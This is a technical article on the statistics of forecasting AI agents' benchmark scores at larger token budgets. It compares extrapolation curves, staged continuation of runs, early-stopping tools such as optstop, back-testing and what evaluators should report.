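Jorgensen and colleagues' full evaluation runs each of 107 tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens per run, for a maximum of 26.75 billion tokens. They report that Bayesian fits, which start from a range of plausible values and update it with new results, already distinguish successive generations of models when fitted to 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens. Those 20 runs use at most 20 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the full evaluation's maximum.

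The narrow spread in token counts probably makes it easier to tell models apart. If two models each solve the same ten tasks once, and token counts vary by about 25% from run to run, a 25% difference in average speed is about two standard errors. With the much wider spread of independent attempts, the models' speeds would have to differ by a factor of three to reach two standard errors. Success rates alone are less precise, since with 20 runs per model, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

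But a test that tells two models apart may not predict the score either will reach at 50 million tokens, and even their order can change in longer runs. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), agents worked for up to an hour on tasks built from scientific software. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes and finished ahead on the leaderboard, 67.1% to 63.1%. An evaluator who stopped every run at ten minutes would have found a clear difference but ranked the two models in the wrong order for longer runs.

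Newly solvable tasks also make forecasting harder. McFadyen and colleagues measured each model's reach, the share of tasks it solves in at least two runs, separately from its token efficiency on those tasks. Reach grew with newer generations on all six benchmarks they analysed, while efficiency improved on only four.

Suppose an old model's curve rises 15 points with each tenfold increase in budget. If short runs show that a new model is twice as fast, shifting the old curve to the left predicts a gain of 4.5 points. But if the new model can also solve a further tenth of the benchmark's tasks, which the old model could never solve, and needs 20 million tokens for each, the gain at 50 million tokens is 14.5 points. Runs stopped at 1 million tokens would not reveal the other 10 points. Jorgensen and colleagues therefore conclude that evaluators will have to keep lengthening runs, with methods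 like theirs as a complement.

### Three curves through the same two scores

Reasonable forecasts can differ widely, as a made-up example shows. An agent scores 10% on a benchmark with 100,000 tokens and 20% with 1 million, and the evaluator wants to forecast its score at 100 million, an extrapolation ratio of 100.

The straight line adds 10 points with each tenfold increase. A logistic curve instead multiplies the odds of success, S/(100 − S), by a constant factor. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4 between the two tests, so the factor is 2.25. If the score can never pass 30%, the curve multiplies S/(30 − S), which rises from 1/2 to 2, a factor of 4.

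| Token budget | Straight line | Logistic curve | Logistic curve with a 30% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 316,000 | 15.0% | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| 1 million | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 million | 30% | 36% | 27% |
| 100 million | 40% | 56% | 29% |

The forecasts differ because they assume different things about the 80% of tasks still unsolved at 1 million tokens. By 100 million tokens, the agent solves 11% of those tasks under the ceiling, 25% under the straight line and 45% under the plain logistic curve.

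At the midpoint of the tested range, about 316,000 tokens, the plain logistic curve is only 0.7 points below the line. The curve with a ceiling matches the line exactly at that point and stays within 0.1 points of it between 100,000 and 1 million tokens.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 7.84 × v/d² runs, where v is the variance of a single result. Near a 15% success rate, v is about 0.125. The evaluator would therefore need about 19,000 runs at the midpoint to distinguish the line from the plain logistic curve, even if they knew the scores at both ends exactly. If they had to estimate the scores at all three budgets from separate runs, they would need about 76,000.

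Reading all three budgets from the same runs is much more efficient. The evaluator then only has to compare how many successes between 100,000 and 1 million tokens fall on each side of the midpoint. The line predicts an even split, and the plain logistic curve predicts 43 to 57. Separating these predictions would take about 384 successes, or roughly 3,800 runs, because one run in ten succeeds in this range. But separating the line from the curve with a ceiling would still take more than 60,000 runs in this range, even if the evaluator knew the exact token count of every success.

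These figures are calculated as if every run were on a new task. Repeated runs on one task add less information because their results tend to agree. In one set-up in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a coding agent succeeded in 34.4% of attempts. Five attempts at the same task had, on average, a 15.5% chance of all succeeding and a 47.1% chance of all failing.

Runs at smaller budgets can test the straight line with less compute. At 10,000 tokens, the line predicts no successes, while the plain logistic curve predicts a 4.7% success rate and the logistic curve with a ceiling predicts 3.3%. A few hundred runs could show that the line is wrong there. But they would reveal little about performance at 100 million tokens, and the evaluator could reasonably respond by fitting the line only to larger budgets.

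The straight-line forecast for 100 million tokens also magnifies sampling error, as the variance formula for the heat test would predict. It equals three times the score at 1 million minus twice the score at 100,000, so errors in both scores are multiplied. With one run on each of 300 tasks, the forecast's 95% interval is about 30% to 50%.

### Planning the runs

More runs stopped at 1 million tokens would narrow that interval, but the evaluator still couldn't tell which formula is right. Similarly, an evaluator who makes 16 attempts at each problem can't learn the success rate at 1,000 attempts by adding more problems. To find the right formula, the evaluator has to do some longer runs.

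#### How many runs to continue

The 4:2:1 plan for heat tests, which puts most units near normal use, does not suit agent runs. A unit tested at 40°C gives a result only at that temperature, but a run capped at 100 million tokens also gives the result at every smaller budget. That run can also cost 100 times as much as one capped at 1 million.

Evaluators already estimate success rates at several token budgets from one set of runs. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes runs capped at 2.5 million and 5 million tokens. The evaluators used each run's outcome and total token count to simulate success rates at many smaller limits, with 95% intervals. One model regularly reached its limit on a set of hacking exercises, but the larger budget barely improved its success rate.

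If the software can pause and resume a run, the evaluator can test in stages. Many runs start with a cap of 1 million tokens. The evaluator then continues a random sample of the unsolved runs to 10 million, and a smaller sample of those still unsolved to 100 million.

Let n_j be the number of runs that enter stage j, h_j the share of them that succeed during it, and c_j its cost per run. The estimated share of tasks unsolved at the end is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃). By a standard result in survival analysis, the variance of its logarithm is approximately

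Σ h_j / [(1 − h_j) n_j].

For a fixed total cost, this is smallest when n_j is proportional to √(h_j / [(1 − h_j) c_j]). If about the same share succeeds at each stage and each run costs ten times as much as in the stage before, the number of runs should fall by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, from stage to stage. AISI continued five of 15 attempts on its simulated network, which is close to this optimum.

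For the made-up benchmark, the evaluator could start 300 runs, continue 100 of them, and then continue 30 of those. If the straight line is right, this plan would use about 3.5 billion tokens and cost roughly $3,000 at AISI's price for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Plan using about 3.5 billion tokens | Standard error at 1 million | Standard error at 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 runs, then 100, then 30 | 2.3 points | 5.3 points |
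| 55 runs, all to 100 million | 5.4 points | 6.6 points |

#### Choosing which runs to continue

*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* describes a method for training experiments that continues only the runs that look promising, which cut costs by up to 98.7%. Used carelessly on agent runs, this method would make the estimated success rate too high, because the abandoned runs would be the ones most likely to fail.

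Weighting can correct for choosing some runs more often than others. Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, predict before each task an upper limit on the number of interactions the agent will need, which should hold for a chosen share of tasks, such as 90%. To check the limits on a restricted budget, their method, PROBE, lets each run continue as far as its limit with a known probability. If a run with a one-in-five chance of continuing needs more than its limit, it counts as five such cases. For the runs it does not continue, PROBE uses a model's guess, with a correction that keeps the estimate unbiased even if the guess is poor. In tests on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following, PROBE gave tighter limits than a comparable method, and the share of tasks within those limits was closer to the intended 90%.

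PROBE makes better use of a few long runs but still needs some, because it requires every run to have a minimum chance of continuing to its limit. If no run can reach 10 billion tokens, there are no runs of that length to weight.

#### Telling the agent its budget

An agent's score 1 million tokens into a longer run can safely be used as its score under a 1-million-token cap only if knowing about the smaller cap would not have changed how it worked. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this knowledge on 136 program-repair tasks by keeping the cap fixed and changing only a sentence in the prompt.

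With a cap of about 1,500 tokens, agents told about the cap succeeded in 57.9% of runs, compared with 60.7% for agents given an irrelevant sentence of the same length and 53.5% for agents given no added sentence. The 2.8-point gap between the first two groups has a 95% interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better, so knowing the cap made little difference. Adding any sentence seems to have mattered more. These results come from a small open model limited to ten turns, and an agent with 100 million tokens has much more room to plan.

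An evaluator can check the effect directly by making 100 separate runs with an announced cap of 1 million tokens and comparing them with the first million tokens of the 300 longer runs. But at a success rate near 20%, this comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more.

#### Short tasks in place of long ones

Shorter tasks can act as the accelerated condition because human working time roughly predicts how many tokens an agent needs. If the agent needs a median of 50,000 tokens for six-minute tasks and 500,000 for one-hour tasks, the same trend predicts a median of 50 million for 100-hour tasks. A test capped at 1 million tokens can cover the six-minute and one-hour tasks if the evaluator treats unsolved one-hour tasks as censored.

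The forecast is imprecise even if the trend holds. Suppose token needs typically vary about threefold in either direction between tasks of the same length. With 30 tasks in each group, the 95% interval for 100-hour tasks is at best 11 million to 220 million tokens.

The trend also can't be used to estimate c, the highest success probability the agent can reach. A third group of tasks, each ten hours long and capped at 20 million tokens, would test both the trend and this ceiling. If the trend holds, the median should be about 5 million tokens. If all the tasks are also within the agent's ability, about 11% should remain unsolved at the cap. A much larger unsolved share would suggest that longer tasks are harder in ways that extra tokens do not fix, or that token needs rise faster than the trend predicts.

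### Saving runs with optstop

An evaluator can free up budget for some of the long runs by not repeating short ones unnecessarily. In August 2026 AISI released optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation once its results are precise enough. As *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains, the tool updates a 97% credible interval as results arrive. This is the range that contains the true score with 97% probability if the statistical model is right. It stops testing when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five points, or when new results barely narrow it. The tool applies these rules both to repeated attempts at one task and to a whole group of tasks.

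Pilditch tried optstop on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, or between 59% and 84% where answers were simply right or wrong. The shortened evaluations' results differed from those of the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

Stopping early will probably save less in agent evaluations. Pilditch's tests used exam questions and writing tasks, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that smaller designs leave less to cut. Jorgensen and colleagues' full evaluation has 535 runs. At a success rate near 50%, even 535 independent runs leave a 97% interval about nine points wide, so the evaluation would never reach a five-point target. Only the rule that stops an evaluation when its interval is no longer narrowing could end it early.

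The number of tokens saved by cutting runs also depends on the cap. Cutting 59% of 535 runs capped at 1 million tokens frees at most 316 million tokens, enough for three runs of 100 million. The same cut at a cap of 50 million frees up to 15.8 billion tokens, enough for about 158 such runs.

When the goal is a projection, the stopping rule should depend on the uncertainty of the forecast rather than of the measured scores. If an evaluator uses separate runs at 100,000 and 1 million tokens and stops when each score is known to within 2.5 points, the straight-line forecast for 100 million tokens is still uncertain by about nine points either way.

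Testing for dangerous abilities needs more caution, because a single success may be the most important result. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so testing continues longer.

Long runs can also bias early results. Optstop requires tasks in random order so that early results are representative, but successful runs end sooner than failed ones. If 100 runs start together, the quick successes finish first and make the interim success rate too high. The evaluator should wait for the whole batch to finish or treat the unfinished runs as censored. Before letting optstop end an evaluation, evaluators can use it in what AISI calls shadow mode, where every run continues as planned and the tool only records when it would have stopped.

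### Testing the forecast on the largest budget

The best use of the most expensive runs is to test a forecast that the evaluator has already written down. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* includes a back-test of this kind. It fitted an S-shaped curve to agents' scores from the first 6.5 hours of work on 134 tasks, then compared the curve's forecast with their actual scores up to 12 hours. The typical error was below one point for all five models.

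That forecast was accurate, but the extrapolation ratio was only 1.8. Over the same ratio, the three curves for the made-up benchmark predict 22%, 23% and 24%. A back-test with an error of about a point could hardly distinguish them, although their forecasts for 100 million tokens range from 29% to 56%. When the ByteDance researchers compared formulas on complete curves of 12, 28 and 72 hours, four S-shaped curves had errors between 0.39 and 0.40 points, compared with 0.72 for the straight line. This is good evidence of a bend on those tasks, but it does not show which S-shaped curve to extend.

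An evaluator who wants to extrapolate should hold back the largest budget rather than a random one, because the two kinds of test can rank formulas differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested formulas by leaving out single token caps inside the measured range and by predicting beyond it. A flexible step curve did about as well as the best formulas beyond the range but much worse on the caps left out inside it.

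On the made-up benchmark, the evaluator would record all three forecasts before continuing any run past 1 million tokens. Suppose that 12 of the 100 continued runs then succeed by 10 million tokens, and three of the next 30 by 100 million. The estimated score at 100 million is

1 − 0.80 × 0.88 × 0.90 = 37%,

with a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 46%. The plain logistic forecast of 56% was clearly too high. The result is compatible with both the straight line's 40% and the 29% from the curve with a ceiling.

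If the target is 10 billion tokens, this back-test has the same extrapolation ratio as the forecast, but it can't detect a change that begins after 100 million tokens. Repeating the test on several models would show how large the errors usually are. AISI's hacking exercises already include runs of up to 50 million tokens by ten models. A researcher could fit each model's results up to 500,000 tokens and forecast its score at 50 million. This would give ten forecast errors at a ratio of 100 without any new runs. For a fair test, the researcher would have to choose the formulas before looking at the later results.

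If an eleventh model came from the same population as the ten, its error would have a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the largest of theirs. The actual risk is probably higher, because newer models can solve tasks that older ones could not.

### What to report

Readers need to see how far the forecast goes beyond the data and how the same method performed when its forecasts could be checked. The table shows a report on the made-up benchmark after the back-test. The evaluator refitted all three curves to the scores at 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens, and the best-fitting ceiling rose from 30% to about 42%.

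| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tested range | 100,000 to 100 million tokens: 300 runs to 1 million, 100 continued to 10 million, 30 continued to 100 million |
| Target and extrapolation ratio | 10 billion tokens, ratio 100 |
| Forecasts from rival formulas | Straight line 55%, logistic 66%, logistic with a ceiling 41% |
| 95% sampling interval | 41% to 70%, if the straight line is right |
| Held-out error, from 1 million to 100 million tokens | Straight line 3 points too high, logistic 19 too high, logistic with a ceiling 8 too low |

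The report should also describe the test conditions, which McFadyen and colleagues found can change the score. These include the agent's software, any feedback on its answers, limits on turns or time, and whether the budget went into one long run or several shorter ones. METR adds that giving every task the same budget differs from giving hard tasks more and easy tasks less, even if the average is the same.

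If the evaluator lacks the budget for a back-test at the same ratio as the forecast, the last row should give both the largest ratio they tested and the error at that ratio. Readers would then not mistake an error of one point at a ratio of 1.8 for evidence about accuracy at a ratio of 100.
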